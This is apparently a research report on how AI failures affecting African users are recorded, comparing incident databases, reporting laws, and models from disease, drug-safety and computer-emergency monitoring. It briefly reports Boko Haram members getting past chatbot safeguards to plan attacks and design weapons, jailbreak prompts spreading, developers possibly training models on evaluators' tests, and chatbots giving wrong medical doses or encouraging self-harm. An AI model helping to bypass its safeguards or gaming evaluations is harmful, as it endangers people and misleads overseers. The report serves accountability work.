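AI failures that no test suite covers usually become known when someone who encounters one tells other people. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two public collections that gather such reports from around the world. Both depend heavily on news coverage.

### Editors and automatic scanning

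Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can you identify an AI system?
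3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Did somebody suffer harm, or nearly suffer it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. They record public allegations but do not investigate them.

The OECD's monitor uses software to make these decisions. Every day it takes in about 1,000 news events from Event Registry, a service that groups articles about the same event. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A third model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. The OECD gives two different figures for how many entries this produces, about 10 a day and about 30. It does not check whether the articles are true. The software collects articles on an event for only four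 days, so later coverage can end up as a separate incident.

The collections also define their terms differently.

| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system contributed to harm | Incident | Incident |
| A bank clerk stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident, because harm nearly occurred | Hazard |
| Researchers find a dangerous mistranslation in a test | Issue, at most | Hazard |
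| A study counts many harms but describes no single event | Issue | Sometimes an incident |

The last row matters for African figures because a continent's count depends partly on how each collection divides harm into records. *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* is a single entry in the OECD's monitor, based on an annual report by the police organisation INTERPOL, and covers $484 million in losses across the continent. The AI Incident Database would normally class such a report as an issue and create incident records only for individual frauds.

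### A common form with no space for language

In 2025 the OECD published a standard form that governments and others could use to report AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible items from four existing schemes to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and the type of harm.

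On the form, the country, the AI system's name and version, and the steps for reproducing the failure are optional. The form has no item for the language in which the system was used. If a chatbot gave good medical advice in English and dangerous advice in Luganda, only the free-text description could show that language was a factor, so counting failures in Luganda would require reading every report. Perset and colleagues allow other organisations to make more items mandatory, so an African body could adopt the form and also require the language, version and exact wording.

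The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit reports to its monitor. Until it finishes, the monitor can include only failures that have appeared in the news.

### Africa's share

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) covers both collections from February 2020 to July 2026. African countries, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live, accounted for an average of about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. Most of the African incidents involved deepfakes, scams and fraud.

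Iradukunda works at the ILINA Program, which studies AI governance from an African perspective. She argues that the databases are not at fault, because they can record only what becomes public, and many harms in Africa never do. Her article appeared on the AI Incident Database's blog, and two of the people who run the database commented on it before publication. Atherton and McGregor, who work on the database, still acknowledge that it probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting.

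Africans may also use AI less. Suppose they account for 10% of the world's use. All else being equal, they would also account for 10% of the incidents. A share of 1.3% would mean that each use in Africa was about an eighth as likely to produce an entry as a use elsewhere. That could be because AI fails less often in Africa, but the share would be the same if failures were twice as common there and each was about a seventeenth as likely to be recorded as one elsewhere.

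Both collections cover the same people over the same years, so lower use also cannot explain why Africa's share is three times as large in one as in the other. According to Iradukunda, the AI Incident Database's editors search African news sources and fact-checking services. The collections' different definitions may explain some of the gap, but their search methods probably matter too.

Language plausibly explains part of the OECD's lower figure. *Event Registry data* describes the method the OECD used before November 2024, which processed more than 150,000 English articles a day. Nearly three quarters of the period Iradukunda examined came before that date. An English-only scanner misses newspapers in Hausa and Swahili, as well as those in French, Arabic and Portuguese, the main languages of the press in much of the continent. Event Registry now collects news in more than 50 languages.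 The OECD is relabelling its older entries by the new method, but this will not add stories that the old method missed.

The old software found 90% of the known incidents in a test set. A similar test with French, Hausa and Swahili articles would show what share of incidents the scanner misses in each language. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in richer and poorer countries, but it too uses only English articles.

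Press coverage affects the number of reported AI failures everywhere. Entries in the AI Incident Database grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and TIME attributes part of the growth to greater media attention. If newsrooms in Lagos or Nairobi have fewer technology reporters than those in London, they will notice fewer failures even if they use the same chatbots.

Deepfakes and fraud dominate the African records, which fits the idea that private harms go unreported. A deepfake circulates in public and a fraud victim notices the missing money, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may be seen by only one person. If lower use were the whole explanation for the few reports, Africa would have fewer incidents than other regions but a similar mix. Deepfake scams are common in the records of other continents too. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the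 monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, privacy and health. Breaking those themes down by country would show whether Africa's mix is unusual.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Less use | Number of conversations by country and language, from the developers |
| Less press coverage | Failures known to fact-checkers and consumer groups that no newspaper reported |
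| Languages the scanner does not read | A sample of stories in African languages, French, Arabic and Portuguese, checked against the monitor |
| Harms that never become public | A survey asking a random sample of users about wrong or harmful answers |

The survey would be the most useful, because it would work even where there are no journalists. It would still miss wrong answers that users never noticed, so evaluators would also need to check a sample of real answers, with the users' permission.

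### From a false reference to a public record

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI and invited comments until 10 June. Its reference list included academic articles that did not exist. Language models often produce such references when asked for sources.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | The department publishes the draft |
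| 25 April | The news site News24 reports the false references |
| 26 April | The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdraws the draft in a statement on X |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references in South Africa's AI policy were fictitious. Malatsi acted after an internal investigation confirmed the problem, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa's AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026).

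The AI Incident Database's editors filed the News24 article and three other reports under incident 1467. They dated the incident 10 April, when the harm began, rather than 25 April, when the public learned of it. The database's *Government of South Africa* page lists the department as the organisation that used the AI. Nobody had established which model produced the references, so the editors identified the makers only as "large language model developers" and "generative AI developers". They listed the South African public among those harmed and wrote that the references were "believed to be" AI hallucinations. The summary includes the department's first response, that the errors did not affect the substance of the draft, but omits the withdrawal.

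This failure took 15 days to discover, even though it was unusually easy to detect. The document was public and in English, anyone could look up the references, and a national news site had a reason to do so.

A similar incident, dated 30 April, followed almost immediately. A Department of Home Affairs white paper on immigration also contained apparently invented references. The department suspended two senior officials and ordered an independent review of its policy documents going back to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first story may have taught people what to look for, much as health workers find more cases of a disease once they have heard of it.

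### Where a wrong answer in Luganda would get lost

Suppose a mother in Masaka, in southern Uganda, asks a chatbot in Luganda how much malaria medicine to give her two-year-old. The chatbot gives the dose for an older child. She has no reason to doubt a fluent answer, so the error will probably go unreported.

If the child becomes drowsy and his mother takes him to a clinic, the nurse treats an overdose. The clinic's register has a place for the diagnosis but none for the advice that led to it. Even if the mother shows the nurse the advice on her phone, neither of them knows whom to tell. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what the harm was. In a European survey they cite, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product had complained to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer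 and only 10% to a public authority.

A journalist might consider one sick child too small a story, or be unable to confirm it without the family's records. Even if a Luganda radio station covered the story, the OECD's software would miss it unless it also appeared as a written article that Event Registry collects.

The nurse could submit a report to the AI Incident Database in Luganda. *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) lists 133 languages in which the database accepts reports, including Luganda, Hausa, Swahili and Tigrinya. The database machine-translates these reports, but McGregor and Varela considered the worst translations too unreliable to publish. A report about a mistranslation could therefore be mistranslated too, and an editor would need to find someone who could read the original.

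Whether the editor accepted it would depend on what happened next:

- If the mother gave the medicine and the child fell ill, the event could be an incident, provided that a public source documented it. A post on social media might be enough.
- If a pharmacist stopped her in time, it could still be an incident, because someone outside the AI system prevented the harm.
- If she ignored the answer, it would usually count as an issue or a product error, even though the next parent might follow the same advice.

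The database's standard is reasonable for a historical record of harm but too high for an early warning system. The third mother has found the same fault as the first, before anyone was hurt.

The developer has the conversation on its servers but has no reason to look at it unless someone complains or its own checks can detect a wrong dose in Luganda.

### Would any law require a report?

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting rules for incidents involving general-purpose AI. China requires companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

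| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents", such as deaths or injuries after a model's weights are stolen or its developer loses control of it | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Such developers, if they earn over $500 million a year | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
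| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply systems for uses such as medical devices and recruitment | Serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

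Suppose a man in Kano, in northern Nigeria, or Kisumu, in western Kenya, dies after following a chatbot's medical advice. Neither California's law nor New York's would cover his death. California's law covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A wrong dose fits none of these three categories, however many people receive it.

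California would not require a report of his death even if he had been an American who died in Sacramento. But an American family could more easily sue the company or interest a national newspaper.

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems would not apply, because companies must report to authorities in the member state where the incident occurred, and a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The duty for powerful general-purpose models comes closest to applying. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of a person and does not specify where the person must be, so a developer that sells its model in Europe might have to report a death in Kano to the Commission. The developer would first have to learn of the death and accept that its model caused it, and the duty does not require anyone to inform Nigeria.

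Deliberate misuse can fall outside the rules too. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report which found that Boko Haram, an armed group operating around Lake Chad, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models extensively. Its members had bypassed the models' safeguards to plan attacks and to design and troubleshoot weapons. California's weapons clause covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so help with ordinary explosives would probably not require a report. Yet the same models are available elsewhere, and a method that defeats their safeguards in Nigeria may work for other groups.

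If Wei and Heim's survey was complete, no African country required anyone to report AI incidents in July 2025. Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia have national AI policies, according to DLA Piper, but a policy does not by itself require companies to report anything. In August 2026 Iradukunda urged African governments to invest in national monitoring and mentioned no reporting law, though one may exist. Kenya and Nigeria require organisations to notify regulators of certain personal data breaches within 72 hours. Those rules might apply if a chatbot leaked the Kano man's medical history, but not if it recommended a fatal dose to him.

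A report to one government may also never reach others. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

### What a reporting system would need

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, to see how an incident reporting system for AI might work. They identify seven design choices: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, what types of incident to report, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made.

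A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other choices in its design. Holding companies to account requires the power to punish them, but learning from failures requires people to admit mistakes, and people who expect a fine will not volunteer much. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems. Compulsory reporting can work where the rules are clear, and they cite research linking mandatory reports of data breaches to a 10.1% fall in complaints of identity theft. However, some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

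The usual model for reporting systems meant for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. It is run by NASA, which has no power over airlines. Staff remove names from the reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of some 800 companies. AI developers might be equally reluctant to join, since they compete fiercely and share little about their models. Wei and Heim also caution that lessons from American industries may not transfer to other countries.

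In event-based disease surveillance, unofficial sources were often the first to report an outbreak, which suggests that reporting of AI failures should start with people outside the companies. For African languages, a reporting desk could accept a voice message from a patient, a screenshot from a nurse or a call from a radio presenter. It should also accept near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a desk that waited for serious injuries would miss most of the useful warnings.

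Somebody then has to check each report quickly. An evaluator could repeat the mother's question in Luganda the same day and have native speakers and a pharmacist judge the answers. The desk would need the exact wording, the date and, if possible, the model version, which the OECD's form leaves optional. If the developer had already changed the model, a failure to reproduce the error would not show that the mother was mistaken.

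Those who report also need protection. A nurse who reports a failure can lose her job, just as a country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourists. If she used an unapproved translation app and passed on a wrong instruction, she is the best witness to the error, but her employer may blame her for it. The suspensions in South Africa may have been justified, but they would not encourage another official to come forward. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court.

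If reports were completely anonymous, no one could call the nurse back to ask what the patient had typed. The OECD's form, by contrast, requires information about the reporter. Confidential reporting would work better for clinics. The desk would know the nurse's name but remove it before sharing the report with her employer, the developer or the public.

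## Where does the comparison with disease break down?

AI failures differ from disease outbreaks in six ways that could make disease surveillance a poor guide. One is that an outbreak spreads from district to district, whereas by the time a nurse reports a dangerous translation, every clinic that uses the software already has the fault, because it has been there since the developer released that version.

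### Errors do not spread, but attacks do

Contagion makes early warning very valuable. Suppose the number of people an epidemic has infected doubles every week. Stopping it three weeks sooner prevents seven eighths of the infections. Now suppose a faulty chatbot gives ten dangerous answers a day. Noticing the fault after 79 days instead of 100 also gains three weeks, but prevents only 210 of 1,000 dangerous answers, about a fifth. That share is somewhat larger if the number of people using the chatbot grows each week, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

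A developer can test a model in Hausa before releasing it, whereas epidemiologists cannot examine a new virus before it infects its first patient. For ordinary errors, testing before release is therefore more useful than detecting failures quickly afterwards.

Some AI harms do spread. People share prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and a fake recording can travel from phone to phone. Such attacks and fake content grow as epidemics do, and a few days' warning could matter a great deal. A flaw in a base model can also turn up in all the apps developers build on it. This is closer to the contaminated cough syrup than to a virus, because each app has the flaw from the start.

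Another difference is that a public description of a working jailbreak gives it to everyone who reads it, whereas a public warning about Ebola does not make the virus more infectious. Nobody can exploit the news that a translation service confuses antibiotics with insecticide, so a warning system should publish errors of that kind quickly. It should tell developers about jailbreaks and other attacks in private first.

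### A model has an owner

Unlike the Ebola virus, an online model belongs to a company that can see how people use it and change it for everyone in a day. Segun and colleagues describe a case from Ghana's 2024 presidential election. OpenAI found that a self-described youth organisation was using ChatGPT to write comments for its social media accounts, and banned the organisation from the service. An outsider reading those comments would have had trouble telling who or what had written them.

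Much of GOARN's work has no counterpart in AI. The network sends specialists abroad for weeks because nobody can stop an outbreak remotely. If a developer can correct a model from its own offices, there is little reason to fly a team to Kampala, although the developer may need help from people who speak Luganda.

Ownership helps only if the owner learns of the problem and has a reason to fix it, and a small language may bring in too little revenue to provide that reason. A correction also doesn't help people who already have the wrong answer, such as a patient whom a clinic has sent home with a printed copy of a mistranslated note.

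Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. Their developers can publish a corrected version but cannot delete the old copies. A start-up that adapted such a model to Wolof two years ago may still be running it, and the developer may not know the start-up exists. The comparison with an outbreak works better for these models, because a warning has to reach many separate places and people in each have to act on it.

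### The thing being tested can change

A developer can alter an online model without telling anyone and train it on the test that evaluators use. Disease tests have a milder version of both problems. Some malaria parasites have lost the gene for the protein that the most common rapid tests detect, so infected patients test negative. Those patients may go without treatment, which helps the altered parasites spread. Eritrea found so many of these parasites that it switched to a different test in 2016.

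A laboratory can freeze a blood sample and examine it again ten years later, but once a company retires an online model, outsiders can no longer check what they found in it. A developer can also correct the exact sentence that a nurse complained about and leave the same mistake in many others. Testers can reduce this problem by withholding some prompts from the developer, a precaution that disease laboratories don't need.

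The developer of an open-weight model cannot change or recall copies that people have already downloaded. This makes the model hard to withdraw but easier to test, because an evaluator in Dakar can run the same version and repeat a failure that somebody found in Nairobi a year earlier.

### Who decides what is dangerous speech?

A laboratory test can show whether a patient has Ebola regardless of what the government would prefer, but no such test can show whether a post incites violence or only insults a minister. This is a serious problem for the 2025 proposal by Segun and colleagues, who want software to flag "incendiary narratives" and want the authorities, among others, to be able to "act swiftly to prevent the spread of harmful content". They also warn that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition.

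Three days before Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook announced that it had removed a network that used fake and duplicate accounts to promote the government, and it linked the network to the information ministry. The government blocked Facebook, then cut off the internet nationwide for almost five days. If an early warning system had detected the network and alerted the authorities, the alert would have gone to the government apparently behind the network.

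Automated moderation can also silence people without any such plan. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, mostly through automated systems. The company would not say which African languages its software covers. One of its former moderators in Kenya, who spoke Amharic, had to judge videos in Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and took it down if many people had. Under that rule, an organised group could get a critic's video removed by reporting it often enough. Chamisa founded a company that builds moderation tools for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

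As with tests for a rare disease, even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. If one post in 1,000 incites violence, a detector that catches 90% of those posts and clears 95% of the rest would be wrong about roughly 98% of the posts it flags. A patient wrongly suspected of having Ebola may spend a few days in isolation, but someone wrongly suspected of incitement could face a visit from the police.

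Ignoring dangerous speech can also cause harm. Segun and colleagues note that Meta's systems missed hate speech and violent content during the war in Tigray. They also say that manipulated public opinion led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers during the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A monitor could make monitoring less dangerous by publishing its criteria and sending alerts to fact-checkers and community peacebuilders rather than to the police, although a government might still demand the data.

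None of this is a strong objection to testing medical answers, because whether "antibiotic" has been mistranslated as "insecticide" is not a political question. But if the office that tested medical answers also monitored speech, fear of that monitoring might deter some people from reporting medical errors, so separate offices should do the two jobs.

### When the state runs the system

The IHR rely on governments to report outbreaks, which works fairly well because an outbreak usually hurts the government too. But a government may benefit from a harmful AI system that it runs, and so have less reason to report it. Segun and colleagues describe fears among activists in Zimbabwe that the authorities will use facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo for surveillance. Ugandan police say that such cameras helped them to arrest more than 836 suspects. A test for errors would miss much of what worries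 the activists, because a camera that recognises protesters correctly is more dangerous to them than one that makes mistakes.

Orembo argues more broadly that many of the harms Africans experience come from the way institutions use AI. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. A lender's model might predict very accurately whether people with bank records will repay a loan and still exclude a market trader who has none, and no set of Swahili prompts would reveal this exclusion.

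She adds that most safety rules assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press that can expose failures. A published test result can lead to a lawsuit or a new rule where these exist, but it may change nothing where they do not.

Orembo's argument changes what a warning system should count, but counting is still useful. Cholera's causes are largely institutional, since it spreads mainly where people lack clean water and sanitation, yet counting cases shows officials where to lay pipes. Counts of rejected loans and stopped welfare payments could be just as useful. The system would need the lender's decisions, broken down by occupation and sex, and a record of what happened to people who complained.

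Orembo gives examples but no figures, so it is unclear what share of African harms arises this way. The mistranslated antibiotic, which she also cites, was a software error that a test did find. Her argument is strongest where the state operates the system, because people harmed by a welfare system cannot rely on the ministry that runs it to pass on their complaints. She wants civil society groups to have a central role because they often encounter such harms long before anyone formally reports them. The WHO's use of unofficial sources is a good precedent, but the WHO still asks the government to verify what it hears.

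### Nobody knows how many people are exposed

If 50 people complain about medical answers in Hausa and 500 about answers in English, the Hausa answers may still be more dangerous. Comparing the two would require knowing how many people ask medical questions in each language, and developers publish very little about this. OpenAI says that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. It doesn't give user numbers for any African language, and its ranking of the fastest-growing languages excludes those with fewer than a million active users.

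Outsiders have found partial substitutes. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 54,841 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. It included at most 250 users from each country, which is enough to compare habits but cannot show how many people use a language. The researchers deleted the conversations afterwards to protect privacy, so nobody can search them for dangerous answers.

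They also found that people in African countries used English far more than expected from the number of English speakers, and made especially little use of languages that the models handled badly. If Hausa speakers switch to English because the answers in Hausa are poor, few people will report problems with the Hausa answers, and the models will look safe in Hausa.

Disclosures by companies can greatly change the number of incidents counted. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. It counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 described individual people, and one of the others drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The paper recommends giving no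 estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

Epidemiologists often lack such figures too, but they can still detect a new disease from a handful of cases. When Abraham and colleagues studied deepfakes, they made a very rough estimate of the use of deepfake software from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Test suites avoid the problem because evaluators know how many prompts they sent. Researchers can therefore find a fault and measure how often it occurs in a test without the missing figures, but they need those figures to estimate how many people it has harmed or to use incident reports to show that one language is riskier than another.

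### What drug safety monitoring does better

A chatbot is more like a medicine than a virus in that it is made by a company, reaches many countries in the same form and does not spread from person to person. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects around 1960, governments looked for a way to notice such harm sooner, and in 1968 ten countries began the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden runs the programme's shared database, VigiBase. UMC's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that each member sets up a national centre and sends reports of suspected side effects to the database.

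VigiBase had about 42.4 million reports by the end of 2025 (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). The reports use standard terms for drugs and symptoms, so analysts can combine reports from more than 160 countries. People can report a symptom without proving that the medicine caused it.

Analysts can find warning signs in these reports without knowing how many people took each drug. They divide a symptom's share of the reports about one drug by its share of the reports about all the others to get the proportional reporting ratio. An unusually high ratio is a warning sign. The same calculation would work for complaints about a chatbot, as these invented figures show.

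| Language | Wrong doses | Other complaints | Total | Share about doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All others | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 | 5% |

The ratio is 20% divided by 5%, or 4, with a margin of error from about 2.8 to 5.6. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a result as a signal if it has at least five reports and the lower end of that range is above 1. Wrong doses in Hausa would easily qualify as a signal, and an evaluator would know what to test next.

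The method would miss a chatbot that was four times worse in Hausa on every subject, because each type of complaint would keep its usual share and the ratio would be 1. Reporting habits also affect the result. In the Americas, the share of VigiBase reports that concerned medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.3% before 2015 to 5.0% afterwards. Panajotovikj and Mestres think better recording is a more likely cause than an increase in mistakes.

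Drug monitoring also gives people somewhere to report problems. In Ghana, companies must report adverse reactions, while patients and health workers may do so on paper, by telephone or through an app. Almost every health facility has a contact person for such reports, according to *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*. A Ghanaian nurse therefore knows whom to tell about a suspect pill, but not about a faulty translation app.

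The African record is a reason not to expect quick results. The first two African countries joined 24 years after the programme began. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Africa* (2016) found that by September 2015 the programme had 35 African members, but they had supplied only 0.88% of all reports. The share was about 1.1% in October 2023 and 1.6% at the end of 2025, but the 2025 figure leaves out reports on COVID-19 vaccines and covers the WHO's African region, so the comparison over time is rough. Africa's share of the AI incidents that the OECD records is similarly small.

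Collecting more reports did not ensure that anyone analysed them. Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, surveyed 50 specialists in 34 countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. All 50 said procedures for collecting reports were in place, but only 14 said the same of procedures for weighing a medicine's risks against its benefits. At least half did not know what share of the reports had been analysed, and one official recalled people asking "where are the fruits" of collecting reports. Regulators mostly copied decisions from richer countries.

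Local analysis can be useful, however. Menang and colleagues cite researchers in Eritrea who linked a malaria treatment to involuntary movements in children and young adults, and others in Uganda who linked an HIV drug to high blood sugar. People in richer countries with little malaria would have been unlikely to notice the first link, and they would be just as unlikely to notice an AI system's error in Tigrinya.

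Drug monitoring is thus the better model for collecting and analysing reports of wrong answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also treats medical reporting systems as a precedent for AI. But a company generally needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine, so the regulator can demand reports in return, while a general chatbot needs no such approval in most countries. A developer can also change a chatbot for all its users overnight, which a drug manufacturer cannot do with its pills.

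### What computer emergency teams do better

In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The United States government responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries have since set up national teams. Segun and colleagues mention that Africa has such teams but that none hosts an AI safety institute.

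These teams are used to handling information that could help an attacker. A researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately, and the team contacts the manufacturer and helps to confirm the flaw. The manufacturer then has time to prepare a fix before the team publishes a warning. The Carnegie Mellon team normally publishes after 45 days even if the manufacturer has done nothing, so a company cannot keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. This process would suit jailbreaks much better than the WHO's public outbreak notices.

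The teams also have experience with products that nobody can withdraw from use. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into a vast number of products. The volunteers who maintained it could publish a corrected version but could not install it for users, so emergency teams around the world told organisations how to find and replace their copies. A dangerous flaw in an open-weight model would require the same work.

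Computer emergency teams are less suited to the rest of the problem. Their engineers cannot judge whether advice in Luganda gives the right dose of malaria medicine, and a correction that blocks one jailbreak may fail against a reworded version. Many national teams also belong to the state. Kenya's is part of the Communications Authority, which in June 2025 ordered broadcasters to stop live coverage of anti-government protests. A court later suspended the order. Journalists might hesitate to tell that body about a failure in a government system.

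| Part of the problem | Most useful model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that users notice | Drug safety monitoring | It can find patterns without user numbers |
| Jailbreaks | Computer emergency teams | They keep details private while the developer works on a correction |
| Flaws in open-weight models | Computer emergency teams | They are used to alerting everyone who runs a copy |
| Comparing failures between languages | Disease surveillance | It has shared case definitions and regular checks on laboratories |
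| Fake content that spreads quickly | Disease surveillance, in part | Speed matters, but people dispute what is harmful |
| Harmful systems run by the state | None of the three | The government usually controls the office that receives the report |

For systems in the last row, people need a court, an independent auditor or a newspaper that the government cannot easily silence. An alert network could supply evidence, but it could not replace those institutions.

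## Who could run an alert network for African languages, and what could it make developers do?

No organisation is known to run an alert network for African languages, but several already do part of the work. Most depend on donors, and some also take money or advice from the companies whose models they would have to criticise.

### Who has the speakers, the staff and the authority?

Masakhane has the speakers an alert network would need. Chenai Chair, who leads its African Languages Hub, recalls in *Linguistic Diversity* (2026) that people "laughed" its members "out of rooms" when they started building datasets in their own languages. By February 2026 the Hub was working on 50 languages, far more than any government office is likely to cover.

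Chair advises people to "follow the money" when looking at the sudden interest in African languages, because companies want new markets. That advice applies to Masakhane too, since Google announced a $3 million grant to Masakhane's foundation in July 2025, and the grant for Masakhane's readiness report came through the industry consortium MLCommons. Chair also asks what happens to a project when its funding ends. A dataset left untouched for a year can still be useful, so a funding gap would do more harm to an alert desk, which would miss every report while it was closed.

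The Global Center on AI Governance, which led the 2025 proposal, has experience coordinating researchers. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), its team of 13 directed more than 140 researchers who collected evidence for its index of responsible AI. With the University of Cape Town, it also leads the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Canadian and British governments fund. The Hub's mission includes helping institutions to detect and reduce harm, according to its *About the Hub* page. In one project, the Hub is working with community organisations to build registers of AI harms to women and girls, which is probably the closest thing any of the candidates has to a reporting desk.

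The Center lists Google and Meta as partners, and a Meta director sits on its advisory board. These ties do not show that either company has influenced its findings, but the Center would need strict conflict-of-interest rules before it issued an alert about a Meta model.

Both organisations belong to the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of 15 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year, including multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender harms for incident reports, procurement advice and tests of health information systems. The network can publish its findings, but it has no authority over governments or developers. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology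 Madras, warned that several safety networks were starting at once and said they should coordinate instead of competing.

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its reviewers gained experience in the joint Swahili tests, and it was a partner country at the 2026 G7 summit, where AI discussions covered incident sharing, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Orembo also says Kenya has a scheme in which its Communications Authority supervises new AI applications, but she thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported models. Kenya also has no mandate to warn Nigeria about an AI failure in Hausa.

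The African Union (AU) could speak for all 55 member states. Its 2024 Continental AI Strategy calls for safety standards, a yearly conference and an expert group on peace and security. Segun and colleagues report that the AU has since appointed the experts, but the strategy's success depends on whether governments turn it into enforceable rules.

The GSMA's members run mobile phone networks, so they could text a warning to thousands of clinics. In July, the GSMA launched ATLAS Umoja AI, a partnership to share data and expertise for building AI in African languages, with the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and four companies, Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha (GSMA, 2026). The announcement includes no budget and no role in testing or alerts. The partnership would also have a conflict of interest if it tested N-ATLAS, the Nigerian language project that Awarri worked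 on.

### One institute or many groups?

Segun and colleagues want an African AI Safety Institute. Orembo wants a regional institute that works through the AU, because 54 countries with very different resources cannot each build a sophisticated testing centre.

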